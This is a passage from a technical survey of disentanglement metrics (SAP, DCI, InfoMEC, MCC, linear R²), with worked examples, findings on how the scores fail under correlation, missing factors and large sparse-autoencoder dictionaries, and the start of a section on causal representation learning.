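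The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score also uses the gap between the two highest entries in each column of the table, but it computes the entries differently. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) introduced the score in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*. For a continuous factor, each entry is the $R^2$ of a linear regression that predicts the factor from one latent, meaning the share of the factor's variance that the regression explains. For a discrete factor, each entry is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the factor from one latent. The score is the gap averaged over the factors.

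For continuous factors, a perfect SAP means that each factor is a linear function of one latent and no other latent predicts it. A nonlinear relationship lowers the score, and so does a second latent that encodes the same factor. When Carbonneau and colleagues stored each of four angles in two identical latents, both SAP and MIG fell to 0. So a low SAP or MIG can mean either that latents mix factors or that several latents encode the same factor. Like MIG, SAP does not fall when one latent encodes two factors.

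### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams avoid compressing these properties into one number. Their framework, DCI, reports a score for each, and it fills the table by examining predictors instead of computing mutual information:

1. Encode a sample of inputs and train one predictor per factor, which sees all the latents.
2. Let $R_{ik} \ge 0$ be the importance of latent $i$ to the predictor of factor $k$.
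3. Compute disentanglement from the rows of $R$, completeness from the columns, and informativeness from the predictors' errors on new inputs.

Eastwood and Williams used two kinds of predictor, lasso and random forests. Lasso is linear regression with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, and a latent's importance is the absolute value of its weight. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, with each test using a single latent. A latent's importance is how much the tests on it improve the predictions. Locatello and colleagues used a related method, gradient boosted trees, with 10,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs.

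For disentanglement, divide each row by its sum, so that it becomes a probability distribution over the factors, and measure how concentrated it is:

$$P_{ik} = \frac{R_{ik}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} R_{im}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{ik}\log_K P_{ik}$$

The sum is the negative of the distribution's entropy. With logarithms to base $K$, the entropy is 0 if the latent matters for one factor only and 1 if it matters equally for all of them. $D_i$ is therefore 1 for a dedicated latent and 0 for a fully mixed one. The overall score is an average weighted by each latent's share of the total importance:

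$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\rho_i D_i, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\sum_k R_{ik}}{\sum_{l,k} R_{lk}}$$

The weights keep latents that no predictor uses from affecting the result.

Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns:

$$\tilde P_{ik} = \frac{R_{ik}}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} R_{lk}}, \qquad C_k = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L}\tilde P_{ik}\log_L \tilde P_{ik}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k$$

The base is now $L$, the number of latents, and every factor counts equally. $C_k$ is 1 if the predictor of factor $k$ relies on a single latent and 0 if it relies equally on all of them.

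Informativeness was originally the prediction error, with 0 as the best value. Later versions reverse the scale; Carbonneau and colleagues, for instance, rescale factors to lie between 0 and 1 and report $1 - 6 \times \text{MSE}$, where MSE is the mean squared error. The squared difference between two independent uniform random numbers in that range averages $1/6$, so random predictions score 0 on average.

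A perfect $D$ means that each latent helps predict at most one factor. A perfect $C$ means that each factor's predictor uses only one latent, and a perfect $I$ means that the predictors make no errors. All three scores can be perfect even if an unused latent tracks a factor perfectly, because an importance of zero shows only that the predictor did not use the latent. In the experiment with duplicated angles, Carbonneau and colleagues measured a completeness of 1.0 with Lasso but 0.7 with random forests. Lasso can put all its weight on one copy and none on the other, whereas the trees in a forest use both. The forest's result is close to the value the formula gives when importance is split equally between two of eight latents, $1 - \log_8 2 \approx 0.67$.

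### A table worked by hand

Suppose three latents and two factors produce these importances:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Latent 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0.4 |

Latents 2 and 3 each matter for one factor only, so $D_2 = D_3 = 1$. Latent 1 is slightly mixed:

$$D_1 = 1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53$$

The rows sum to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4, for a total of 1.9. Disentanglement is therefore

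$$D \approx \frac{1.0 \times 0.53 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 1}{1.9} \approx 0.75$$

For completeness, factor 1 depends on latent 1 alone, so $C_1 = 1$. Factor 2 is spread over all three latents:

$$C_2 = 1 + 0.1\log_3 0.1 + 0.5\log_3 0.5 + 0.4\log_3 0.4 \approx 0.14$$

The average is 0.57.

If the same numbers are instead mutual information divided by each factor's entropy, the gap is $0.9 - 0 = 0.9$ for factor 1 and $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$ for factor 2, so the MIG is 0.5.

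Disentanglement is fairly high because latents 2 and 3 each encode only factor 2, and latent 1 mixes factors only slightly. MIG is lower because latents 2 and 3 are nearly tied as the best latent for factor 2. Splitting factor 2 between two latents also lowers completeness, but completeness uses all three entries in that factor's column, whereas MIG uses only the top two.

If one latent with the row (0, 0.9) replaced latents 2 and 3 in the table, MIG would rise to 0.85 but disentanglement would stay the same. A table with the rows (0.9, 0.9) and (0, 0) has a MIG of 0.9 but a disentanglement of 0, because a single latent carries both factors. Splitting a factor across latents matters to someone who wants to read it from one latent, while mixing factors in one latent matters more to someone who wants to change one factor without disturbing the others.

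Completeness also depends on the number of latents. Adding a dead latent to the original table leaves $D$ and MIG unchanged but raises $C_2$ from 0.14 to 0.32, because the logarithm's base becomes 4. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, the size that Bricken and colleagues studied closely, the same three-way split would give $C_2 \approx 0.89$. Completeness scores are therefore hard to compare between a VAE with ten latents and an SAE with thousands.

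*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) first scales each column of the table to sum to 1, so that all factors have equal influence. This changes $D$ here from 0.75 to 0.76. The effect would be larger if the columns had very different sums.

### InfoMEC

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, keep DCI's division into three properties but return to mutual information. They object that nonlinear DCI takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to settings such as tree depth, and that both problems get worse with more latents. Their scores, together called InfoMEC, are InfoM for modularity, InfoE for explicitness and InfoC for compactness.

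Let $N_{ik}$ be the mutual information between latent $i$ and factor $k$, divided by the factor's entropy. After removing inactive latents, they compute

$$\mathrm{InfoM} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{L}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\max_k N_{ik}}{\sum_k N_{ik}} - \dfrac{1}{K}}{1 - \dfrac{1}{K}}$$

The fraction inside the sum is the share of a latent's information that is about its main factor. If the latent is equally informative about all factors, the share is $1/K$, which the rescaling maps to 0. InfoC does the same for columns. Hsu and colleagues prefer a share to a gap because a gap ignores all but the two largest entries. For continuous latents, they replace bins with an estimator based on distances between neighbouring points. They found this estimator less sensitive to its settings than binning.

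For the table above, InfoM is 0.93 and InfoC is 0.63. InfoM is higher than DCI's disentanglement partly because it weights all active latents equally, so the two dedicated latents count for more. It also measures the mixing in latent 1 by its main factor's share, 0.9, while even a small second entry sharply lowers DCI's entropy-based score.

InfoE measures explicitness, which is how well a linear model predicts the factors from all the latents together. For continuous factors it is $R^2$. Explicitness can be high even when modularity, measured by InfoM, is low. On Kim and Mnih's 3D scenes, an ordinary autoencoder had an InfoE of 0.98 but an InfoM of 0.41, so a linear probe could predict the factors almost perfectly from latents that mixed them. Restricting each latent to a few learned values and applying strong regularisation raised InfoM to 0.95, with InfoE at 0.99.

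A representation cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact if it has more active latents than factors. If each active latent carries information about exactly one factor, at least two must encode the same factor. Hsu and colleagues rank compactness last partly for this reason.

### How hard the factors are to read

Because informativeness depends on the predictor, Eastwood and colleagues extended DCI to DCI-ES, which adds scores for explicitness ($E$) and size ($S$).

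To measure explicitness, they train a series of probes with increasing capacity, $\kappa_1 < \dots < \kappa_T$. Capacity could be the depth of a random forest's trees or the number of extra parameters in a neural network. They plot the error of each probe on new data against its capacity, and compute the area $A_k$ between this curve and its lowest point, up to the capacity where it reaches that point. Then

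$$E_k = 1 - \frac{A_k}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell_k^{\,b} - \ell_k^{*})}$$

where $\ell_k^{\,b}$ is the error of a baseline that ignores the representation and $\ell_k^{*}$ is the lowest possible error, often 0. The overall score is the average over factors.

For example, suppose three probes have capacities 0, 1 and 2, the baseline error is 1 and the lowest possible error is 0. If the probes' errors are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the area is $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$ and the denominator is 1, so $E_k = 0.5$. If the error instead fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, $E_k$ would be 0. A score of 1 means that the simplest probe already does as well as any other. A useless representation, such as a constant code, can also score 1 because no probe beats the baseline and the curve is flat, so explicitness is meaningful only when considered together with informativeness.

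Size is $S = K/L$, the number of factors divided by the number of latents. Eastwood and colleagues report it because factors tend to be easier to predict from larger representations. They trained autoencoders on photographs of a robot arm, labelled with seven factors. Going from 10 latents to 500 raised informativeness from 0.99 to 1.0 and explicitness from 0.72 to 0.93, but lowered $S$ to 0.01. Part of the gain comes from the linear probe, which has more parameters when the representation is larger.

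They also built an artificial code in which every latent was a nearly even linear mix of all seven factors. Ideally, such a code would score $D = C = 0$ and $I = E = 1$. Neural-network probes gave $D = 0.13$, $C = 0.22$ and $I = E = 1.0$. With random forests, explicitness ($E$) dropped to 0.72, presumably because trees test one latent at a time and need many tests to undo a mixture.

Explicitness was also the best predictor of usefulness in their experiments. Across 30 representations and 14 simple tasks, its correlation with average performance was 0.96 for neural-network probes, while the correlations for disentanglement and completeness were much weaker. But in each task, a low-capacity probe predicted either a linear combination of the factors or the answer to a yes-or-no question about one of them. Explicitness measures performance under these conditions, so the result may not extend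 to other tasks.

### What perfect scores imply about identifiability

Eastwood and colleagues proved that certain combinations of perfect scores correspond to the classes of maps in the previous section. They assumed that there are as many latents as factors, all scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Perfect scores | The encoder identifies the factors up to |
|---|---|
| $D = C = I = E = 1$ | reordering and changes of sign |
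| $D = C = I = 1$ | reordering and an invertible function of each factor |
| $I = E = 1$ | an invertible linear map |

The first and third rows also require the simplest probe to be linear. If $D = 1$, each row of the importance table has at most one nonzero entry. If $C = 1$, each column has exactly one, which equals 1 once the columns are scaled to sum to 1. If the table also has as many rows as columns, it pairs each latent with a different factor. If $I = 1$ as well, the predictor recovers each factor exactly from its latent. When the predictor is linear, the latent must be a multiple of the factor, and since both have variance 1, the multiple is 1 or −1. When the predictor is nonlinear, the latent can be any invertible function of the factor. If $D$ and $C$ are not required to be 1, the latents may mix the factors, as in $(\theta + c,\ \theta - c)$.

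The first two results also require that the importance $R_{ik}$ can be zero only if the predictor of factor $k$ doesn't use latent $i$ at all. A measure based on average performance could violate this condition by assigning zero to a latent that improves some predictions and worsens others by the same amount. Eastwood and colleagues warn that the measure they used for neural networks may have this problem. Random forests' importances meet the condition, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover random forests because they aren't invertible functions.

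In practice no score is exactly 1, so Eastwood and colleagues suggest looking at which one is lowest. If $E$ is low while the others are high, for instance, the encoder has probably separated the factors but distorted them.

### Matching by correlation, and linear probes

Research on identifiability more often uses the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. To compute it, take the absolute correlation between every latent and every factor, find the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and average the matched correlations:

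$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\mathrm{corr}(z_k,\ \hat z_{\pi(k)})\big|$$

Here $\pi$ assigns a different latent to each factor, and the absolute value ensures that flipping a latent's sign does not change the score. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so a Pearson MCC of 1 means that each matched latent is a rescaled and possibly shifted copy of its factor. Spearman correlation first replaces each value by its rank, so it equals 1 for any relationship that always rises and $-1$ for any that always falls. A smooth, invertible function of one number must always rise or always fall, so the elementwise nonlinear maps of the previous section do not lower the Spearman MCC.

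What a latent encodes besides its matched factor affects MCC only if it lowers the correlation. When $L > K$, MCC doesn't depend on the unmatched latents, which may be copies or mixtures of the same factors.

The $R^2$ of a linear probe dispenses with matching. Fit a linear regression that predicts each factor from all the latents, then compute

$$R^2_k = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \big(z_k^{(n)} - \tilde z_k^{(n)}\big)^2}{\sum_n \big(z_k^{(n)} - \bar z_k\big)^2}$$

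where $n$ runs over the test inputs, $\tilde z_k$ is the prediction and $\bar z_k$ the factor's mean. An average of 1 means that every factor is a linear function of the latents plus a constant. It is therefore the right score for recovery up to affine maps.

Four of the codes for the arrow show how the scores differ, if direction and colour are independent and uniform from 0 to 360 degrees:

| Code | MCC (Pearson) | MCC (Spearman) | Linear $R^2$ |
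|---|---|---|---|
| $(-2c,\ 3\theta)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(c^3,\ \theta^2)$ | 0.94 | 1 | 0.89 |
| $(\theta + c,\ \theta - c)$ | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1 |
| $(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ c)$ | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The mixed code $(\theta + c,\ \theta - c)$ has a perfect $R^2$, and its MCC is as high as 0.7 even though neither latent favours either factor. So complete mixing can produce a fairly high MCC, at least when there are only two factors. The code $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, c)$ is modular and loses no information, yet it scores below 1 on all three measures. MCC can match only one of the two direction latents to that factor, and a linear probe can't recover an angle from its sine and cosine.

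### The scores side by side

In the table below, "factor values" means the value of every listed factor for every input in the sample. The last column gives the kind of map between factors and latents that each score is designed to rate as perfect. In every case, the latents can be in any order.

| Score | Property measured | Labels needed | Class of map targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | Disentanglement, loosely | Batches with one known factor fixed | Any function of each factor, over one or more latents |
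| FactorVAE | Disentanglement | Batches with one known factor fixed | Any function of each factor, over one or more latents |
| MIG | Completeness | Factor values | Elementwise nonlinear |
| SAP | Completeness | Factor values | Rescaling, for continuous factors |
| DCI disentanglement and completeness | Each separately | Factor values | Rescaling with Lasso, elementwise nonlinear with trees |
| DCI informativeness | Informativeness | Factor values | Any map the predictor can undo |
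| DCI-ES explicitness | Ease of reading the factors | Factor values | Affine, if the simplest probe is linear |
| InfoM and InfoC | Disentanglement and completeness | Factor values | Elementwise nonlinear |
| InfoE | Informativeness to a linear model | Factor values | Affine |
| MCC, Pearson | One-to-one correlation | Factor values | Rescaling |
| MCC, Spearman | One-to-one correlation of ranks | Factor values | Elementwise nonlinear |
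| Linear $R^2$ | Informativeness to a linear probe | Factor values | Affine |

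## Where these scores go wrong

By 2019, several research groups had proposed ways to train disentangled VAEs, and others had proposed scores to judge them. Locatello and colleagues compared many of both under the same conditions, in a study that they published that year and extended in 2020. (They also proved an impossibility theorem, which the section on causal representation learning covers.)

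### A comparison of 14,000 networks

Locatello and colleagues compared six training methods, each of which adds a different penalty to the VAE's loss. They ran every method at six penalty strengths on eight sets of images, and repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights. This produced more than 14,000 networks, all with the same architecture and ten latents. They then rated each network with seven scores: BetaVAE, FactorVAE, MIG, SAP, DCI disentanglement, Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score, and the interventional robustness score.

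On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in a score. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. With a lucky seed, a model trained with poor settings often scored higher than a better-tuned one.

Every score needs labels or control over the factors, which is a practical problem because the methods are meant for data without labels. Locatello and colleagues looked for a substitute among quantities that need neither, such as the reconstruction error, and found none that reliably picked out the disentangled networks. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on labelled data and reusing that setting elsewhere. With the same score and images but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random one in 81.9 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.6 per cent on different images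 and to 52.7 per cent when the score changed too.

A later label-free approach compares networks trained from different seeds and favours those that learn similar latents. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (Estermann, Marks and Yanik, 2020) used it to guide training and found that the networks consistently learned only the factors that change the picture most. Networks can resemble each other because they have all missed the same factors, and one example scored 0.899 for similarity but 0.198 on MIG and 0.210 on DCI disentanglement.

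### How far the scores agreed

On the pictures of hearts, ovals and squares, most of the scores ranked the networks in Locatello and colleagues' study similarly. The exceptions were the modularity score and, in part, the interventional robustness score. Agreement was weaker on other images, and even scores that usually agree can conflict over individual networks. MIG and DCI disentanglement were one of the two most closely correlated pairs, yet two networks trained on Kim and Mnih's 3D scenes got these results:

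| | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Second network | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The first network's MIG score is twice the second's, but its DCI score is much lower. When Locatello and colleagues varied one latent at a time and inspected the decoded images, the two networks looked about equally disentangled, with the second perhaps slightly better.

The scores conflict partly because they measure different things. When Locatello and colleagues computed them all from the same table of latents and factors, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness agreed closely with one another and less well with DCI disentanglement. The other cause is that researchers fill in the table differently. For one network, object colour and object size appeared to be the most entangled factors when the entries were importances from boosted trees, but viewing angle and wall colour did when the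 entries were mutual information. Locatello and colleagues recommend DCI's way of summarising the table, ideally applied to both importances and mutual information. They also found that rankings were fairly stable when they computed the scores from 10,000 labelled images, but much less so with 100.

### Whether the scores predicted usefulness

One argument for disentanglement is that later tasks should need fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by predicting the factors from the latents, using logistic regression and boosted trees trained on 10 to 10,000 examples. Most of the scores correlated with accuracy on the hearts, ovals and squares, but the correlation was weak or absent on some other images, such as cars. Even where they correlated, disentanglement may not have been the reason, since some of the scores may partly measure how much information the latents contain.

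To test whether more disentangled networks needed fewer examples, they divided each network's accuracy with 100 examples by its accuracy with 10,000. Networks with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The clearest exception was boosted trees on the 3D scenes, where higher DCI disentanglement and MIG scores were associated with higher ratios.

These tasks only require recovering the factors, and separating the factors helps little when a classifier can combine latents. Locatello and colleagues cite other work in which disentanglement helped with fairness and abstract visual reasoning, where the structure of the representation matters more. Disentanglement can therefore still be useful, but the negative result means that a good score can't replace a test of the intended use.

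### Training on correlated factors

The factors varied independently in all of these image sets, which is rare in real data. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 networks on images in which they had correlated two factors. In one case, larger objects in the 3D scenes tended to appear at larger viewing angles.

"On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data" proves that a VAE that perfectly fits data with correlated factors must be entangled. The VAE's prior treats the latents as independent, so if one latent stood for size and another for angle, the decoder would produce every combination of the two, including some missing from the data. A network can match the data better by mixing the factors. In many of the trained networks, one latent tracked size and angle increasing together, and another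 tracked deviations from that pattern.

To measure the mixing, Träuble and colleagues treated the table of importances as a set of links between latents and factors. They deleted links weaker than a threshold and checked whether two factors were still connected through shared latents. The highest threshold at which a pair stays connected is its entanglement score. Under the strongest correlation, size and angle scored 0.38, while the median for the other pairs was 0.09. Without the correlation, both figures were 0.08. The effect was smaller on the hearts, ovals and squares (0.17 against 0.13) and on images of a robot arm (0.20 against 0.16).

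Träuble and colleagues found that the usual scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger, on either correlated or uncorrelated test images. They attribute this partly to averaging. The 3D scenes have six factors and therefore 15 pairs, so one badly entangled pair has little effect on the overall score. If two particular factors might be entangled, it is better to examine that pair directly.

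A little supervision removed much of the problem. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear regression that replaced the two mixed latents with estimates of size and angle, which lowered the pair's score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differ in only one factor worked better, and often gave a perfect DCI disentanglement score even though the factors remained correlated.

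### Encoders built by hand

A surprising score from a trained network could reflect a flaw in the network or in the metric. Joshi and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by sampling factor values and computing the latents from them with a formula, instead of training an encoder. They usually use five factors and 1,000 samples. Because the correct result is known in advance, any departure from it is a failure of the metric.

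They concentrate on MCC, the $R^2$ of a probe, and DCI disentanglement, because these are the scores that researchers on identifiability use. Of 62 papers that they reviewed from 2020 to 2025, 25 relied on MCC, 9 on $R^2$ and 2 on DCI. They ask four things of a score:

1. It should not depend on how strongly the factors correlate.
2. It should be 1 if the encoder recovers everything that varies independently, and lower otherwise.
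3. It should not change merely because the encoder has more latents.
4. It should be close to 0 for latents that are pure noise.

None of the scores they tested meets all four requirements.

### Correlation between the factors

Suppose two factors have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and the encoder adds a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each to the other:

$$\hat z_1 = z_1 + \varepsilon z_2, \qquad \hat z_2 = \varepsilon z_1 + z_2, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1$$

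Joshi and colleagues show that each latent's correlation with its main factor is

$$r(\rho) = \frac{1 + \varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon\rho}}$$

If there are no other factors, this is also the MCC. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the same encoder scores 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 when $\rho = 0.9$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the two factors become nearly interchangeable, so a mixture of them correlates almost perfectly with either. In the experiments, a mixed encoder reached an MCC of 0.97.

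The bias can also be downward. For the code $(\theta + c,\ \theta - c)$ from the arrow example, a correlation of 0.9 between direction and colour lowers the MCC from 0.71 to 0.60, because the difference between two strongly correlated quantities with similar variances correlates only weakly with either of them. In both cases, the score changes without any change in the encoder.

DCI disentanglement fell almost to 0 for all but the mildest mixing, so its scores for a moderately mixed encoder and a useless one were barely different. MIG dropped from about 0.8 to 0.2 even for a perfect encoder as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99. Only $R^2$ was unaffected by the correlation, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors. But $R^2$ is also 1 for the mixed encoder, so it doesn't measure whether individual latents separate the factors.

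Factors in natural data are often correlated. Training on correlated factors makes a representation more likely to mix them, as Träuble and colleagues found, and computing MCC on the same data can then hide the mixing.

### Missing factors

Joshi and colleagues next built encoders that copy some of ten independent factors exactly and omit the others. MCC stayed at 1.0 even when nine of the ten were missing, because the implementation averages only over matched pairs, and a single latent gives a single pair. Dividing by the number of factors instead would give 0.1. The average $R^2$ fell in proportion to the number of factors retained.

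The evidence on DCI is mixed. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, disentanglement and completeness both tend to 1 in this situation, because a factor that no latent predicts has zero importance everywhere and drops out of the weighted average. Yet the disentanglement scores they plot decline steadily as factors disappear. The scaling of the importances may explain the difference. If the entries for every factor must sum to 1, as in DCI-ES, then even an unpredictable factor adds importance to unrelated latents. Informativeness falls either way, so it is worth reporting all three DCI scores.

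An encoder loses no information by omitting a factor that the others determine. When one factor was the cube of another, $R^2$ and DCI disentanglement stayed near 1, as they should, after the encoder dropped the cubed factor. When a factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, no score distinguished this harmless omission from a real loss of information, and the scores that fall when a factor is missing fell here too.

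Redundant factors can also lower the DCI disentanglement score of a perfect encoder. If $z_2 = z_1^3$ and each factor has its own latent, a tree-based probe can predict either factor from either latent, so it may spread importance over both. A linear probe mostly avoids this, because each factor has a latent that matches it exactly.

### More latents than factors

SAEs usually have far more latents than a researcher has concepts, so the third requirement matters most for them. Joshi and colleagues varied the ratio of latents to factors and found that the scores could be too high or too low.

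The first test used an encoder that spread each factor over its own group of latents. With two latents per factor, the latents were the factor's sine and cosine. With more, each latent was active only in one interval of the factor's range. No latent responded to more than one factor, and a suitable function of each group recovered its factor. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1, but MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to about 0.65 with ten, because MCC matches each factor to only one latent.

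In the second test, every latent was a linear mixture of all the factors. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, even though the added latents were also mixtures and the encoder separated the factors no better. A likely explanation is that among many random mixtures, a few happen to be dominated by one factor, and the probes rely on those few. DCI weights each latent by how much the probes use it. In a dictionary with thousands of latents, the probes can draw on far more latents, although Joshi and colleagues tested no more than 200.

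All the scores stayed steady for only one kind of oversized encoder, which held rescaled copies of the factors. With two latents per factor, the scores still distinguished mixed encoders from separated ones.

### Pure noise

Joshi and colleagues replaced the latents with random numbers unrelated to the factors. MCC reached 0.83 when there were half as many latents as samples.

The reason is that MCC searches for the best match. Over $n$ samples, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is rarely exactly 0. It varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For each factor, the matching can choose among roughly $m$ latents, and the largest of $m$ such chance correlations, ignoring sign, is about $\sqrt{2\log m / n}$, where the logarithm is natural. If latents greatly outnumber factors, hardly any factor loses its best candidate to another, so the average over factors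 is about as large:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MCC}] \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{n}}$$

This is a floor that MCC reaches with no information at all. It doesn't depend on the number of factors. For a representation with 4,096 latents and 500 samples, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 8.32}{500}} \approx 0.18$$

Joshi and colleagues also give a rule of thumb, that MCC is unreliable once $m/n$ reaches 0.1. They warn that work on language models routinely exceeds this, and give the example of a Llama model with 4,096 activations per token and a few hundred samples. But the rule and the formula diverge for large $m$:

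| Latents $m$ | Samples $n$ | $m/n$ | Noise floor from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 8.2 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 16 million | 500 | 32,000 | 0.26 |

With 4,096 latents and 500 samples, $m/n$ is about eighty times the threshold, yet the floor is lower than with ten latents and 100 samples, where $m/n$ only just reaches the threshold. About 1,700 samples would lower the floor for 4,096 latents to 0.1, even though $m/n$ would still be around 2.5. The number of samples matters much more than the number of latents, which enters the formula only through its logarithm.

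The rule seems to come from small cases. An appendix compares the formula with observed scores at four ratios of latents to samples, from 0.1 to 1. The formula's values match those for ten latents and 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples. The observed scores are well above them, ranging from about 0.3 to 0.95. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to approximations that are poor at this scale, but that may not fully explain it. The best of ten chance correlations over 20 samples averages only a little over 0.4, while the observed score at that ratio was 0.83. The scores may have come from fewer samples than the ratio implies. Either way, noise is unlikely to score 0.83 on a large dictionary with several hundred samples.

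The formula could still be too optimistic for SAEs, because it assumes that chance correlations are roughly normally distributed, and this assumption fails for rare events. Suppose a concept is present in 5 of 500 sentences and a latent is active on only one sentence, which is one of those five. Their correlation is 0.45. In a dictionary with thousands of rarely active latents, such coincidences are easy to find.

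Joshi and colleagues measured $R^2$ on samples that the probe had not seen, so it stayed near 0 for noise at every size tested. DCI disentanglement was close to 0 with many samples and moderately inflated with few.

### Practical remedies

The most useful precaution takes little compute. It is to calculate every score for a noise encoder with the same numbers of latents, samples and factors, and report the result next to the real one. An MCC of 0.3 means little if a noise encoder scores 0.2. For an SAE, shuffling the latents' values across inputs gives a better baseline than uniform random numbers because it preserves how often each latent is active. Another option is to match latents to factors on half of the samples and compute the correlations on the other half. With 250 samples in the second half, the MCC for noise would average about 0.05 regardless of the number of latents, provided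 the correlations are roughly normally distributed.

Joshi and colleagues also advise comparing an encoder that has more latents than factors with a control that has as many latents as factors. If both mix the factors equally, but the control scores 0.4 on DCI disentanglement and the encoder, with ten times as many latents, scores 0.8, the difference is due to the number of latents.

No single score is enough when latents outnumber factors, so they recommend reporting several and using disagreements between them to diagnose problems. For instance, a high $R^2$ with a low MCC could mean that the latents mix the factors or that several latents share each factor. DCI disentanglement can help tell these apart, though large dictionaries inflate it. When there are as many latents as factors and the factors are independent, all three scores are reliable given enough samples. MCC settled by about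 100 samples in most of the tests, but DCI disentanglement needed 500 or more.

Joshi and colleagues did not study discrete factors, but most concepts that researchers label in text are discrete, such as past or present tense. The numerical thresholds from their experiments may therefore not apply to language models. Researchers can still use the baselines by running them on the same sentences and labels as the SAE.

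## Causal representation learning and tests by intervention

Locatello and colleagues compared 14,000 networks and found no quantity that could reliably identify the disentangled ones without labels. They also proved that very different representations can fit the same unlabelled data equally well, which helps explain this result. In response, researchers in causal representation learning use more informative data. They allow for factors that cause one another, and try to recover these factors from interventions or from data that record similar changes.

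### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose a picture depends on two independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density depends only on $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, so it looks the same from every angle. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

These are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder that first undoes the rotation and then draws the picture produces the same pictures with the same probabilities, so nothing in the data favors $(z_1, z_2)$ over $(z_1', z_2')$. But an encoder that outputs the rotated pair is entangled, because raising $z_1$ by 1 raises both of its latents by 0.71. VAEs usually assume normally distributed latents, and *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) points out that this assumption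 builds the ambiguity into the model.

Other distributions remove the ambiguity if the data are a linear function of the factors. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) states the classical result that if $x = Bz$ and the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, the data determine $B$ up to reordering and rescaling. The result does not hold if two or more factors are Gaussian.

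Once the function can be nonlinear, the shape of the distribution no longer helps. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) restates a theorem that Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999, according to which some function $g$ turns any random vector into independent standard normal variables. One can therefore apply $g$, rotate by some matrix $M$, and undo $g$:

$$z' = g^{-1}\big(M\,g(z)\big)$$

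The result, $z'$, has the same distribution as $z$ but mixes its components. For two independent factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, $g$ replaces each value with the standard normal value at the same percentile. The pair (0.5, 0.84) becomes (0, 1), the 45-degree rotation turns this into (−0.71, 0.71), and undoing $g$ gives (0.24, 0.76). The pair (0.5, 0.5) does not change. So when only the second factor changes, from 0.84 to 0.5, both components of $z'$ change.

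Locatello and colleagues proved that, for two or more independent factors $z$ with a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and every output depends on every input ($\partial f_i / \partial u_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere). The same pictures could therefore have come from $z$ or, through a different decoder, from $f(z)$, and we can't tell from the pictures which factors are the real ones. An encoder that recovers $z$ perfectly from pictures alone is completely entangled with respect to $f(z)$.

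The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that happens to suit a particular method. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires both a method with built-in biases and data that match them.

### Structural causal models and the do-operation

A structural causal model describes how variables produce one another. Each variable gets its value from an assignment

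$$z_i := f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i,\, u_i)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for its parents, meaning the variables that directly cause it, and $u_i$ is noise. The noise terms are independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which must not contain loops.

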